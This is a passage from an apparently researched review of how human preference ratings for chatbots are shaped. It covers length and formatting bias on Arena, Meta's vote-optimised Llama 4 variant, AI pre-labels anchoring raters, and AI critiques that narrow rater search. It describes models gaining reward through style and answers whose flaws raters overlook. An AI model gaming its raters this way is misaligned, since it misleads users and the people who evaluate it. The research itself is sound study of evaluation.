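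None of these experiments can show that a preference has changed, because each measured it only once or over a single session. Raj and colleagues ran their label studies from March 2023 to June 2024, but used different people and texts. *Art-ificial Intelligence* (2023), their first report, found a penalty for emotional first-person poems but none for short stories, whereas their later experiments found one for stories too. Readers may have become warier of AI in between, or the early experiments may have missed a small effect. Researchers would need repeated ratings of the same texts to tell which. Years of reading AI text may also have strengthened, weakened or not changed the taste behind the 67% preference for GPT-4o's stories.

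## Rating records on the length, formatting and wording of chatbot answers

Public rating sites keep dated records of which chatbot answers people choose. The best known is Chatbot Arena, later called LMArena and now Arena, which has collected votes since 2023. A visitor types a question, two anonymous models answer side by side, and the visitor picks one, declares a tie or marks both as bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Longer and more heavily formatted answers tend to win. It is harder to tell why they win and whether voters have come to expect them.

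### Separating style from substance

The site ranks models with the Bradley–Terry formula, in which each model gets a strength β, just as each answer gets a score from a reward model. If voters like long answers, a model can climb the ranking just by writing more. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the research group that then ran the site introduced a correction called style control. It adds four features of the answers to the formula, namely their length and their numbers of headers, lists and bold phrases:

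P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β(A) − β(B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)))

Each z is the difference between the two answers on one feature, and each γ is the weight that voters seem to give that feature. To get z, the researchers divide the difference by the sum of the two values, then rescale the result so that one unit is one standard deviation. Before rescaling, a gap of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) gives 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens, but only 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520. A regression then finds the strengths and weights that make the actual votes most probable.

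Suppose model A beats model B in 60% of votes, and A's answers are longer by one unit of z but have the same formatting as B's. A's lead is ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.405, or 70 points on the site's scale, where 400 points means odds of ten to one. In 2024 the weight on length was 0.249, so length accounts for 0.249 of the lead. The remaining 0.156 is worth 27 points, and the formula predicts that A would win only 54% of votes if the answers were equally long. The regression can separate the effect of length from a model's strength because the gap in length varies from question to question, even between the same two models.

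Length had by far the largest weight. Lists came next at 0.031, but their weight rose to 0.111 when the researchers left length out, presumably because long answers usually contain more lists. With all four corrections, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th place to 18th and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. LMSYS warned that length may correlate with real quality, for example when an answer explains its reasoning step by step.

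A similar correction already existed for a test in which an AI model judges the answers. According to *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), the correction made the test harder to game with wordy answers and brought its results closer to Chatbot Arena's. The Arena ranking had no length correction at the time, so the AI judge probably favoured longer answers more than human voters did. AI judges now differ in how they treat length. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 favoured padded answers, GPT-4o was almost neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter version.

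### What voters reward in 2026

In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed about 137,000 French-language votes on 116 models from Compar:IA, the French government's rating site. For each feature, the table shows how much an answer's odds of winning rise when it exceeds its rival by one standard deviation. All the figures account for which models wrote the answers.

| Feature | Counted alone | Counted with the other formatting | Counted with length and language too |
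|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7%* |
| Emojis | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8%* | +2.4% |
| Length | | | +8.3% |
| Vocabulary variety | | | +16.8% |

*Not statistically significant. The researchers give no significance tests for the first column.

These associations are modest, since an 11% rise in the odds turns an even contest into a win rate of 52.6%. The association between lists and winning seems sizable on its own, but it almost disappears once the regression includes the other features that usually come with lists. Vocabulary variety, the share of different words within each stretch of 50 words, keeps more of its association. This may be because voters like varied prose, or because they like specific answers, which need more terms.

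Voters also seem to respond to layout more in some situations than in others. Bold text raised the odds by 15.8% when people voted after one question but by only 3.1% after a longer conversation, and it showed no benefit in translations. Extra length went with a 44.6% rise in the odds among shorter answers and a 6.3% rise among longer ones, as one would expect if people want enough detail rather than as much as possible. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that in August 2025 the site stopped applying style control to AI search by default because style had different effects there. These differences suggest that people favor layout when it helps them rather than wanting bullets in every answer, though people who continue a conversation may differ from those who don't.

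It is still unclear whether the preference for formatting is a bias. A better model may organise its answers better, in which case the correction also discounts some real quality. Zilinskas and colleagues compared the rankings with seven tests of ability that don't depend on votes. Correcting for formatting slightly reduced agreement with all seven, although each fall could be chance. If formatting had merely misled voters, agreement should have risen. The correction can still move a model by dozens of places. On the live site in July 2026, it moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to 1st and Mistral Medium 2508 from 2nd to 28th.

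Raters sometimes favour an answer's appearance over its accuracy. Surge AI describes an Arena vote for an answer claiming that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, though the company sells data from human raters and so has a commercial interest in criticising a site that relies on volunteers. More systematically, *Style Over Substance* (2025) reports higher ratings for answers with factual errors than for answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes.

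### Llama 4 and a model built to win votes

In April 2025, Meta released its Llama 4 models and advertised the Arena score of an "experimental chat version" of one of them, Maverick. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that this version ranked second on the site, or fifth with style control. The version Meta released ranked 32nd. In the more than 2,000 comparisons LMArena published, the experimental version consistently wrote longer, more formatted answers with frequent emoticons.

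LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and announced stricter rules (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Yann LeCun later said, as he was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit". According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, he meant that the team had used different models for different tests.

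The experimental version fell only three places under style control, so length and formatting, at least as the site measured them, don't explain most of its lead over the released one. Tone may explain some of the rest. That same month, Chen, Chiang and colleagues added emojis and emotional tone to style control in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, and the experimental Maverick was among the models that fell. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Emojis had a weight of about zero, so they probably weren't why people voted for it. The two versions may also have differed in substance. Scores on the site are so close together that a small drop in score can move a model down many places.

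### How training turns a mild taste into a habit

Meta seems to have catered to voters' tastes on purpose, but ordinary preference training can do the same by accident. If 55% of raters prefer a bulleted answer to an otherwise equal paragraph, the reward model learns to score the bulleted answer only ln(0.55 / 0.45) = 0.2 higher. But a chatbot can easily add bullets to almost any answer and gain that 0.2 each time. The score it is trained on doesn't show that 45% of raters would have preferred the paragraph.

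Several studies fit this account. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found a consistent but modest preference for longer answers in a set of human ratings. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier work in which training greatly amplified a slight preference of this kind. For formatting, *From Lists to Emojis* reports that biased examples making up less than 1% of the data can give a reward model a significant bias.

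Newer reward models do not all favour long answers, however, at least in mathematics. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. DeBERTa, an older model, picked the correct solution 84% of the time when that solution was wordy and 50% when it was concise. The other four did better when the correct solution was concise. One of them, from the Allen Institute for AI, scored 81% with concise solutions and 56% with wordy ones. Developers may have overcorrected for length bias, or these models may have learned that a good proof is short.

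Removing the preference for longer answers altogether also causes errors. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes two methods that weakened the link between length and reward but more than doubled the failure rate on questions for which human raters preferred the longer answer.

### Words that raters slightly prefer

Juzek and Ward looked for the same mechanism behind words such as "nuanced" and "underscore". They had two versions of a small Llama 3.2 model, from before and after preference training, each continue 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020. The later version used "nuanced" 51.4 times per million words, compared with 0.6 for the earlier version. Other researchers had named 32 words as typical of AI, and the later version used 28 of them more often. The later version was also trained to follow instructions and avoid unsafe content, but Juzek and Ward know of no evidence that this kind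 of training promotes such words.

They then tested whether people like these words. They reduced 50 abstracts to keywords and had the later version write 500 new abstracts from each set of keywords. They scored each new abstract by how much the use of its words had risen between the two versions. After discarding any abstract with a notorious word such as "delve", they chose 30 pairs. The abstracts in each pair had the same keywords and nearly the same length, but only one was rich in the promoted words.

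Juzek and Ward recruited 400 people, 90% of them in Africa and the rest in Southeast Asia, because AI companies often hire raters in poorer countries where English is widely used. Almost half failed the attention checks, answered too fast or left too early. The others made 4,039 choices and picked the abstract rich in promoted words 52.4% of the time.

The argument is that training would amplify this preference, which is small enough to miss easily. But the evidence for it is weaker than the reported significance test (p < 0.01) suggests, because the test treats all the choices as independent, although each person made up to 20. Juzek and Ward's second analysis allows for differences between people and between abstracts. It gives the same 52.4%, with a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. The result is therefore only 1.5 standard errors above an even split, which could easily be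 chance.

The preference also disappeared in pairs where the richer abstract contained "nuanced". Participants chose that abstract only 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. Juzek and Ward suggest the word stood out and put people off, as "delve" does. They hadn't planned this comparison, and judging from the averages, only about eight of the 30 pairs contained the word, so something else about those abstracts could explain the result.

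If the overall preference is real, it supports the view that models learned their vocabulary from raters. Juzek and Ward suggest two possible reasons for it. Most of these words were becoming more common before chatbots existed, so raters, who tend to be young, may have favoured newer usage. Or people skimming an unfamiliar text may take impressive words as a sign of quality. The experiment can't show that the preference came before AI, because participants made their choices well after ChatGPT's release and some may have picked it up from chatbots.

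### Have raters come to expect the chatbot format?

If exposure had taught voters to expect long, structured answers, the style-control weights might have grown. The site's two reports on style allow a rough comparison.

| Feature | Weight in August 2024 | Weight in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.238 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.020 |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.029 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.014 |

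The weights hardly moved in those eight months, which is mild evidence against a fast change in taste. But the second regression also included tone and emojis, and both the models and the questions had changed. The French figures can't extend the series to 2026, because Zilinskas and colleagues measured differences between answers on another scale. The weights could also fail to reflect a growing expectation of headings, because once nearly every answer has them, voters rarely see a plain answer they could reject.

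There is much better evidence that voters' standards have risen in general. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzes 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all on pairs of models whose versions stayed fixed. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. Across the 14 pairs with many votes in both years, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, with an increase in every pair.

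The rise was nearly as large after Chen, Zheng and Zhu allowed for the language, subject and difficulty of the questions, so harder questions don't seem to explain it. The share also rose by 1.9 points a month among returning voters, tracked by network address, so new voters don't explain it either. People who arrived later were harsher from their first recorded vote, perhaps because they had already used better chatbots elsewhere.

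So people came to judge the same models more harshly as AI improved, but the votes don't show what they found lacking. Answers from 2023 models may have begun to look too short and plain, or their mistakes may have become more obvious to people who had seen better answers. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share stayed flat through 2024. If layout had become much more or less important to voters, that share would probably have changed, although gains for some models could have cancelled losses for others.

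Since March 2026, Arena has interrupted one in ten of its ordinary chats to show the user answers from two randomly chosen models. It found that a model had an advantage if it came from the same company as the model that had written the earlier replies. This bears more directly on exposure, because users may have got used to that company's style during the conversation. But they may also have liked the company to begin with, or its second model may have been better at continuing what the first had started.

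Researchers studying paid raters would also need dated copies of the rating instructions, because new instructions could change the raters' choices even if their tastes stayed the same.

Some users want less of the chatbot style. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected reactions to the Llama 4 answers that had won votes, and one person called them "absurdly obnoxious and bad". Raters may not feel the same way. Juzek and Ward note that criticism of words like "delve" comes mostly from richer countries, while many raters live in poorer ones. People who complain online also see the answers as examples of a known chatbot's style, whereas voters see them as replies to their own questions.

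The evidence lacks an experiment that changes only the presentation of answers. Zilinskas and colleagues propose randomly adding or removing formatting while keeping the content the same, which would show how much formatting alone affects votes. Repeating the experiment over several years could also show whether that effect is growing.

Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the site began to rank models with reward models based on millions of its users' preferences, so a new model can get a score before people have voted on it. If voters tire of bold text and bullet points, the reward models will still give higher scores to answers that use them until Arena retrains the reward models on newer votes.

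## Experiments with AI-suggested labels and reference answers

Unlike Arena's voters, who choose between two answers without advice, paid raters often start from a model's pre-label and confirm or correct it. This can save a lot of work, but the final label usually enters the dataset as a human judgement, even if the rater would have chosen something else without the suggestion. In most experiments on this practice, pre-labels changed people's judgements substantially, and they influenced experts too.

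### Raters who confirm GPT-4's labels

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports one of the most thorough of these experiments, with 410 raters recruited online. The main material was 200 excerpts from group conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination. Raters ticked which of 20 themes came up in each excerpt, such as an employer's influence on a health decision or mistrust of the vaccine. The task is very open to interpretation, and raters in a trial run had agreed with each other only at low to medium levels.

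A control group saw only the excerpts. Three other groups also saw themes that GPT-4 had picked. The first saw them as a line of suggested tags below the excerpt, the second saw the same line with a note that the tags came from AI, and the third saw them already highlighted among the options. Five people in each group labelled each excerpt. The table shows the share of GPT-4's labels that the raters also gave.

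| Raters who had to choose the label | No suggestions | GPT-4's suggestions visible |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

The ranges cover the three ways of showing the suggestions. Highlighting raised full agreement the most, to 38%. Raters found the suggestions about equally helpful whether or not they knew AI had made them.

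Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the result. Raters failed about 12% of the simple comprehension questions hidden in the task, with no significant difference between groups. Raters who saw GPT-4's suggestions also spent longer on each excerpt (66 to 79 seconds, against 54 in the control group), though they had to answer an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. They felt more confident in their answers, so asking raters how sure they were would not have revealed the problem.

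### How confirmed labels raise a model's score

Researchers often use human labels as an answer key for testing models. Schroeder and colleagues found that GPT-4's average F1 score was 0.47 against the control group's labels and 0.79 against the labels of raters who had seen its suggestions as text. They repeated the test with Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, and its score rose from 0.44 to 0.79.

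F1 combines precision, the share of the model's labels that also appear in the answer key, and recall, the share of the key's labels that the model found.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

One of the themes was "basing decisions on data", which applies when a speaker weighs research or evidence about the vaccine. The control group found it in 4 excerpts, and raters who saw GPT-4's suggestions as text found it in 19. Suppose GPT-4 gave this label to 18 excerpts:

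- If all 4 of the control group's labels are among the 18, precision is 4/18 = 0.22, recall is 4/4 = 1, and F1 is 0.36.
- If 15 of the assisted group's 19 labels are among the 18, precision is 15/18 = 0.83, recall is 15/19 = 0.79, and F1 is 0.81.

Schroeder and colleagues published the two F1 scores but not the number of matches, so the figures 18, 4 and 15 are inferred from the scores. The exact counts are uncertain, since an appendix table lists only 12 GPT-4 labels for this theme, but GPT-4's labels were the same both times and only the answer key changed.

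The extra labels would also change what a health department learned from the conversations. Data was the rarest of three personal motives for getting vaccinated in the control group's labels, but it tied for second in the assisted labels.

An experiment from before chatbots suggests that AI-suggested labels raise some models' scores more than others, which can change the ranking. Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, studied parsers, programs that work out the grammar of a sentence. Five trained students made three answer keys for 360 sentences by learners of English. For one key, a student labelled each sentence from scratch and another student checked the labels. For the other two, students corrected the output of a parser, either Turbo or RBG, without knowing where the labels came from. The table shows how many words each parser then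 got right.

| Answer key | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
|---|---|---|
| Students' own labels | 82.3% | 82.1% |
| Turbo's labels, corrected by students | 89.2% | 84.9% |
| RBG's labels, corrected by students | 84.4% | 87.9% |

The parsers tied on the students' own key, and each scored clearly higher than the other on the key made from its own output. Each also scored higher on the other's key than on the students' own, presumably because the two programs make some of the same choices. Language models may also make similar choices. In the New York data, Llama's labels matched GPT-4's better (0.62) than either model's labels matched the control group's.

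### Why agreement between raters is no reassurance

People who build datasets usually check quality by measuring how often raters agree. This works when raters judge independently, because they are unlikely to make the same random mistake, but raters who have all seen the same suggestion can easily do so.

Suppose each of five raters accepts a suggested label 80% of the time, whether it is right or wrong. All five will then accept it 33% of the time (0.8⁵), and a majority will accept it 94% of the time. Because these rates are the same for right and wrong labels, the raters' agreement is not evidence that the label is right.

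*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which errors in pre-labelled data were more systematic than the errors people made on their own. A majority vote removes many random errors but keeps an error that most raters have accepted. GRE raters who could see a machine's scores also agreed with each other more.

Suggestions don't always have a large effect on agreement. For *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two raters checked a model's emotion labels for 40 Polish texts and agreed with the model, and with each other, 70% to 80% of the time. When the researchers hid the model's labels, agreement fell only slightly, but the work took about 50% longer, and they went back to showing the labels. The extra time shows why researchers are tempted to leave labels visible, but two raters and 40 texts provide only weak evidence that the labels had little influence.

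### Whether expertise protects

Experts also seem to be swayed by AI labels, though online raters with no special knowledge of a subject may be easier to sway. In an earlier study, *The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024), four policy experts labelled the topics in interviews about AI policy in India. Each expert labelled one interview alone and another with GPT-4's labels visible. With the labels visible, their average agreement with GPT-4 rose from 43.9% to 71.5%, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100% is perfect agreement, and GPT-4's measured precision rose from 44.0% to 71.4%. The experts also worked more than twice as fast.

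The increase varied widely between experts. One expert's agreement with GPT-4 rose from 29.0% to 84.4%, and another's only from 59.6% to 62.2%. Since each expert labelled different interviews with and without help, the second expert may have been more independent or may have had an interview that was harder to agree on.

In an earlier stage, the experts decided which topics the list should contain. The two who started from GPT-4's 22 topics mostly merged or deleted them, and ended with 12. The two who started from nothing ended with 27. All four then agreed on a final list of 20, including five topics that GPT-4 had missed. One of these was policing and surveillance, which the experts defended strongly in the discussion. The experts who got suggestions seem to have spent their effort editing them instead of looking for missing topics, though a longer list isn't necessarily better.

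Medicine offers a clearer test because the right answer is often known. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate breast X-rays on a standard scale of how suspicious they look. Each X-ray came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists rated the images correctly.

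| Radiologists' experience | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a lot, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the images wrong when the suggestion was wrong. These figures compare correct suggestions with wrong ones, not with having no suggestion, so they don't show how many of the 12 images the radiologists would have misjudged anyway. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of such studies, Sánchez (2026) adds that the AI was simulated and had a far higher error rate than systems in clinical use.

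Sánchez also describes a small study that includes the missing comparison. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. They over-relied on the AI in the strict sense, because their median detection rate on the cancers it missed fell from 71% without it to 39% with it.

Being able to check a particular suggestion may protect people from accepting its errors. Beck and colleagues had 2,784 people check supposedly AI-extracted figures against tables of companies' greenhouse gas emissions. The participants caught 82% of misspelled or invented numbers and about 77% of numbers taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of mistakes that required understanding the reporting rules. Specialists should do better on those, but even they have little to check against when judging whether an explanation is clear.

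People sceptical of AI caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures. People who had to supply the right number whenever they rejected a suggested one made fewer corrections, perhaps because accepting a suggestion was less work. A bonus for the most accurate raters made no meaningful difference.

### When the suggestion is better than the unaided label

Following a suggestion is sensible if it is better than the rater's own choice. The New York control group may have overlooked "basing decisions on data" while working through 20 options, in which case 19 labels could be closer to the truth than 4. Schroeder and colleagues can't settle this, because they compared GPT-4 with other online raters and not with experts. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a model found labels that people had missed, such as "vegetarian" for an Italian sentence meaning "This doesn't look vegetarian!"

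There is also strong evidence of benefit in medicine. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial that randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI support. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard procedure.

A simple calculation shows how suggestions can help on average and still do harm. Suppose raters are right 70% of the time on their own, 90% of the time after a correct suggestion and 30% of the time after a wrong one. If a share q of the suggestions is correct, their accuracy with help is

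0.9q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.6q

Raters' accuracy exceeds 70% when more than two thirds of the suggestions are correct, and it rises to 84% with a model that is right 90% of the time. But on the model's mistakes, which human review is supposed to catch, raters' accuracy falls from 70% to 30%.

Berzak and colleagues directly compared the corrected labels with labels students had made from scratch. Where the answer keys disagreed, a student who had not worked on the sentence ranked the options without knowing their source. The from-scratch labels won 57% to 64% of these comparisons. They did best against labels that only one parser had proposed, while labels that both parsers had proposed were nearly as good as the from-scratch ones. Two students had worked on each from-scratch label and only one on each of the others, which may explain part of the difference. Current models are much better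 than parsers were in 2016, so their suggestions might win such a comparison today.

People don't always take good advice, either. In another trial that Sánchez describes, 50 physicians worked through difficult cases, and half of them could use GPT-4. That half scored 76% and the others 74%, though GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians had to consult the model themselves, whereas raters see a pre-label without asking for it.

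Even if pre-labels improve a dataset, researchers can't use it as an independent test of the model that suggested them. The case for pre-labels is also weaker for preference comparisons. If a developer wants to know which sleep advice people prefer, a rater who likes the plain paragraph isn't making a mistake for a pre-label to correct. A pre-label might alert her to a factual error, but if it only shifts her choice towards the model's, the developer learns less about what she prefers. Raters didn't choose between two chatbot answers in any of these experiments, so the effect on such choices could be larger or smaller.

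### Reference answers that began as model output

A reference answer influences a grade less directly than a pre-label does. People often write references by editing a model's output. For *MMTE* (2024), a test of how well models translate metaphors, native speakers edited translations from four models. The paper describes this as common practice.

In *StalePO*, Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the original model's output remains after such editing. Human editors at Amazon had corrected an older system's English-to-Hindi translations. Turning that system's output into the edited versions took about 43 changes per 100 words on average, while a newer model's output needed about 52. The edited version was closer to the old system's output in 55% of 24,220 passages and closer to the new model's in 24%. This is expected, since editors are supposed to fix a translation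 rather than start again, but it matters when their work becomes the reference.

Dhaipule and colleagues then trained the newer model in several ways. The version trained to imitate the edited translations gained 8.4 points on BLEU, a common measure of overlap with a reference, but the share of its translations that passed all seven quality checks rose by only 1.8 percentage points. Another version raised that share by 14.9 percentage points, and professional translators found a similar gain. Yet this version did worse than all the others, including the untrained model, on three of the four measures of similarity to the references.

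One reason is that Amazon's style guide specified everyday borrowed words, such as "enter" written in Hindi script, while the references used a formal Hindi word. The version that followed the guide therefore lost points for not matching the older wording. "Better" here partly means closer to that guide, and the winning version was somewhat less accurate than the untrained model. Still, scoring against human-approved references clearly favoured an earlier model's style over the style the company now wanted.

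Editing sometimes removes a draft's weaknesses. In *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026), translators tended to produce worse final versions from worse drafts, but one system's poor output did not seem to hold back experts in language technology. The best drafts also did not lead to the best final versions.

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025), a test of AI health advice, gave some physicians answers from OpenAI's models and asked them to write better ones. The physicians improved on answers from the 2024 models, but on average not on those from the April 2025 models. The newer answers may have left little to improve, or the physicians may have trusted them too much. HealthBench avoids part of the problem with reference answers because it grades models against lists of criteria written by physicians, instead of by similarity to one ideal answer.

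Little research has tested whether a model-written reference changes how people grade other answers. The closest experiments used AI graders. In *Curse of Knowledge* (2025), the graders gave inflated scores to answers structured like the reference, regardless of quality. *A User-Centric Multi-Intent Benchmark for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the models Qwen and GLM strongly favoured their own answers when they graded against references they had written. When GPT-4 wrote the references, the three models ranked in the same order whichever of them did the grading.

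Human graders might also favor answers that resemble the reference, but they can decide that a reference is poor. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), raters scored the reference texts alongside the output of four models and gave the references the lowest overall ratings. Researchers could test whether resemblance affects human grades by randomly assigning graders a human-written or model-written reference and having all of them grade the same answers.

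### After the suggestion disappears

The labelling experiments measured people's judgements while they could see the suggestions. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, each rater took part in only one condition, so none labelled excerpts without GPT-4's suggestions after getting used to them.

Choi and colleagues' design allows a crude check of whether GPT-4's influence carries over to later unaided labelling. Two of their experts labelled one interview with GPT-4's help and then another alone. When they worked alone, their agreement with GPT-4 averaged 44.3%, almost the same as the 43.4% for the two experts who worked alone first. This shows no sign of carry-over. But there were only two experts in each group, the groups labelled different interviews alone, and the pair who worked alone first had already used GPT-4's suggestions when drawing up the list of topics.

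## Experiments with AI critiques shown to raters

A rater who has twenty minutes to judge a long answer or a few hundred lines of code will miss flaws. If raters keep missing the same kind of flaw, training can reward answers that contain it. Some developers have therefore tried showing raters an AI critique. Checking a flaw that someone has pointed out is usually easier than finding it. Unlike a pre-label, a critique leaves the verdict to the rater, but she may check the flaws it mentions and stop looking for others.

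### Raters find more flaws with a critique

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) worried that a model could learn to write answers that look good to raters but have flaws raters tend to overlook. In an early test at OpenAI, described in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, they trained a model to criticise summaries. They then asked raters to list every flaw they could find in a summary of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. Some raters also saw up to eight critiques from the model and could adopt any of them with a click.

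Raters listed about 50% more flaws when they saw the critiques. In a stricter test, some workers wrote summaries with a deliberately hidden flaw, which raters found 45% of the time with critiques and 27% without. Raters don't seem to have accepted many bad critiques, since the writers of these summaries judged 71% of the flaws listed with help to be valid, compared with 73% of those listed without it.

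But the raters with help listed fewer flaws of their own. They adopted about as many of the model's critiques as unaided raters found flaws. So if an unaided rater lists ten flaws, a rater with help lists about fifteen, ten from the model and five of her own. She may have searched just as hard, because the model's critiques could include flaws she would have found anyway.

The critiques also lowered the average rating of model-written summaries, from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Most of the model's critiques were about missing content, and this type of complaint increased the most. A reward model trained on such ratings would probably learn to penalise omissions more than wordiness, which could lead to longer answers, but Saunders and colleagues didn't test this. They had first tried having raters compare answers, but found that task harder to work with.

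McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, used a stronger critic, CriticGPT, which OpenAI built from GPT-4 to find errors in code written by ChatGPT. Contractors wrote critiques either alone or starting from CriticGPT's comments. The joint critiques covered the serious problems much more fully than those the contractors wrote alone, but no more fully than CriticGPT's own. They also contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's, though more than the contractors' own.

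This fits how the contractors worked, since they often kept or deleted CriticGPT's comments but less often added new ones. They mostly edited, like the policy experts who spent their effort merging and deleting GPT-4's suggested topics.

CriticGPT was also useful outside programming. McAleese and colleagues ran it on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called flawless. In 24% of the cases where it reported a problem, a person who reviewed the answer with the critique found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, a second rater disagreed that strongly with the first 6% of the time. This comparison overstates CriticGPT's benefit, because the 24% seems to cover only answers that it had criticised. The researchers warn that critic models may remove some human biases but introduce new, consistent ones, which could make training worse. They didn't test this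 by training a model on the assisted ratings because of the cost.

### How a rater can find more flaws but search less

Suppose an answer about sleep has ten flaws. An AI critique points out six of them: five missing pieces of advice and an outdated figure. It doesn't mention that the answer is condescending, repeats itself, makes its best tip hard to find and takes too long to read. Without the critique, a rater has a 50% chance of finding each flaw. With it, she accepts all six flagged flaws but, because she already has a list, has only a 25% chance of finding each of the other four.

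| Flaws found on average | Without the critique | With the critique |
|---|---|---|
| Six flagged flaws | 3 | 6 |
| Four unflagged flaws | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 5 | 7 |

Suppose a rater working alone finds five of an answer's ten flaws, including two of the four that an AI critique misses. With the critique, she finds all six flaws it lists but only one of the other four. Her total detection rises from 50% to 70%, while her detection of the unflagged flaws halves. She could find six flaws, one more than she finds unaided, by copying the list without reading the answer. A higher total therefore doesn't show that a rater is still searching, and researchers have to count the unflagged flaws separately.

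A critique that helps each rater can still reduce the number of flaws a group finds. If three raters work alone and their misses are independent, all three miss a given flaw 12.5% of the time (0.5³), so together they find 8.75 of the ten flaws on average. With the critique, they find the six flagged flaws and an average of 4 × (1 − 0.75³) = 2.3 of the others, or 8.3 in total. The group does slightly worse because its members find more of the same flaws. Real raters often overlook the same things even without AI, which would make the group's loss smaller or turn it into a gain.

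### Programmers who looked where ChatGPT pointed

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested for this narrowing in code review, where one programmer checks another's code for problems. The 29 developers had an average of 11 years' programming experience. They completed 72 reviews of small programs, such as a maze generator and a to-do list, in which the researchers had planted 48 flaws. The developers worked alone in a third of the reviews and started from a review by ChatGPT (GPT-4) in another third.

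The last third simulated a perfect critic. The researchers wrote a review that named every planted flaw, had ChatGPT rephrase it, and told the developers that AI had generated it. The table gives averages per review unless otherwise noted. The number of issues developers added is the number in the final review minus the number they kept.

| | No AI review | ChatGPT's review | Review naming every planted flaw |
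|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the review supplied | none | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Supplied issues kept | none | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Issues the developer added | 7.7 | 4.7 | 5.6 |
| Issues in the final review | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted flaws found | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | usually 100% |
| Different lines discussed across all 24 reviews | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Time taken | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |

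Tufano and colleagues report that developers kept an average of 89% of the issues ChatGPT raised, though the averages in their table give about 81%. With ChatGPT's review, developers reported more issues but no more of the planted flaws, which were the most serious. On a severity scale from 1 to 3, two outside developers rated the planted flaws at 2.2 and the other issues ChatGPT raised at 1.6. One planted flaw that ChatGPT missed made a number converter use base 8 instead of base 16 for hexadecimal numbers.

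Developers also stayed close to the places ChatGPT had flagged. A typical review discussed about as many lines with ChatGPT's help as without, but different developers discussed more of the same lines. In one program, three unaided reviewers raised eight issues at places that neither of the other two mentioned, while three reviewers with ChatGPT's review raised three.

The planted flaws allow a rough estimate of how much less developers found on their own when they had ChatGPT's reviews. The reviews named 42% of these flaws on average. If developers had kept all of those and found half of the rest, as unaided developers did, they would have found 0.42 + 0.5 × 0.58 = 71%. They found about 50%, so if they kept every flaw ChatGPT named, they caught only one in seven of those it missed ((0.50 − 0.42) / 0.58 = 14%). This estimate mixes averages with medians, and the flaws ChatGPT missed may also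 be harder for people to find.

The perfect review, a complete list of the planted flaws, did not clearly reduce further searching. Developers who started with it added 5.6 other issues. Unaided developers reported 7.7 issues, about two of them planted, so they found between five and six others. ChatGPT's reviews were about twice as long and may have left developers with less energy to search, or looked more complete than they were.

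With 24 reviews in each condition, the study is also too small to measure the effect precisely. The best estimate is that ChatGPT's review made no difference to the odds of finding a planted flaw, but the results are compatible with anything from halving the odds to doubling them. The differences in time could be due to chance. Developers were about equally confident in all three conditions.

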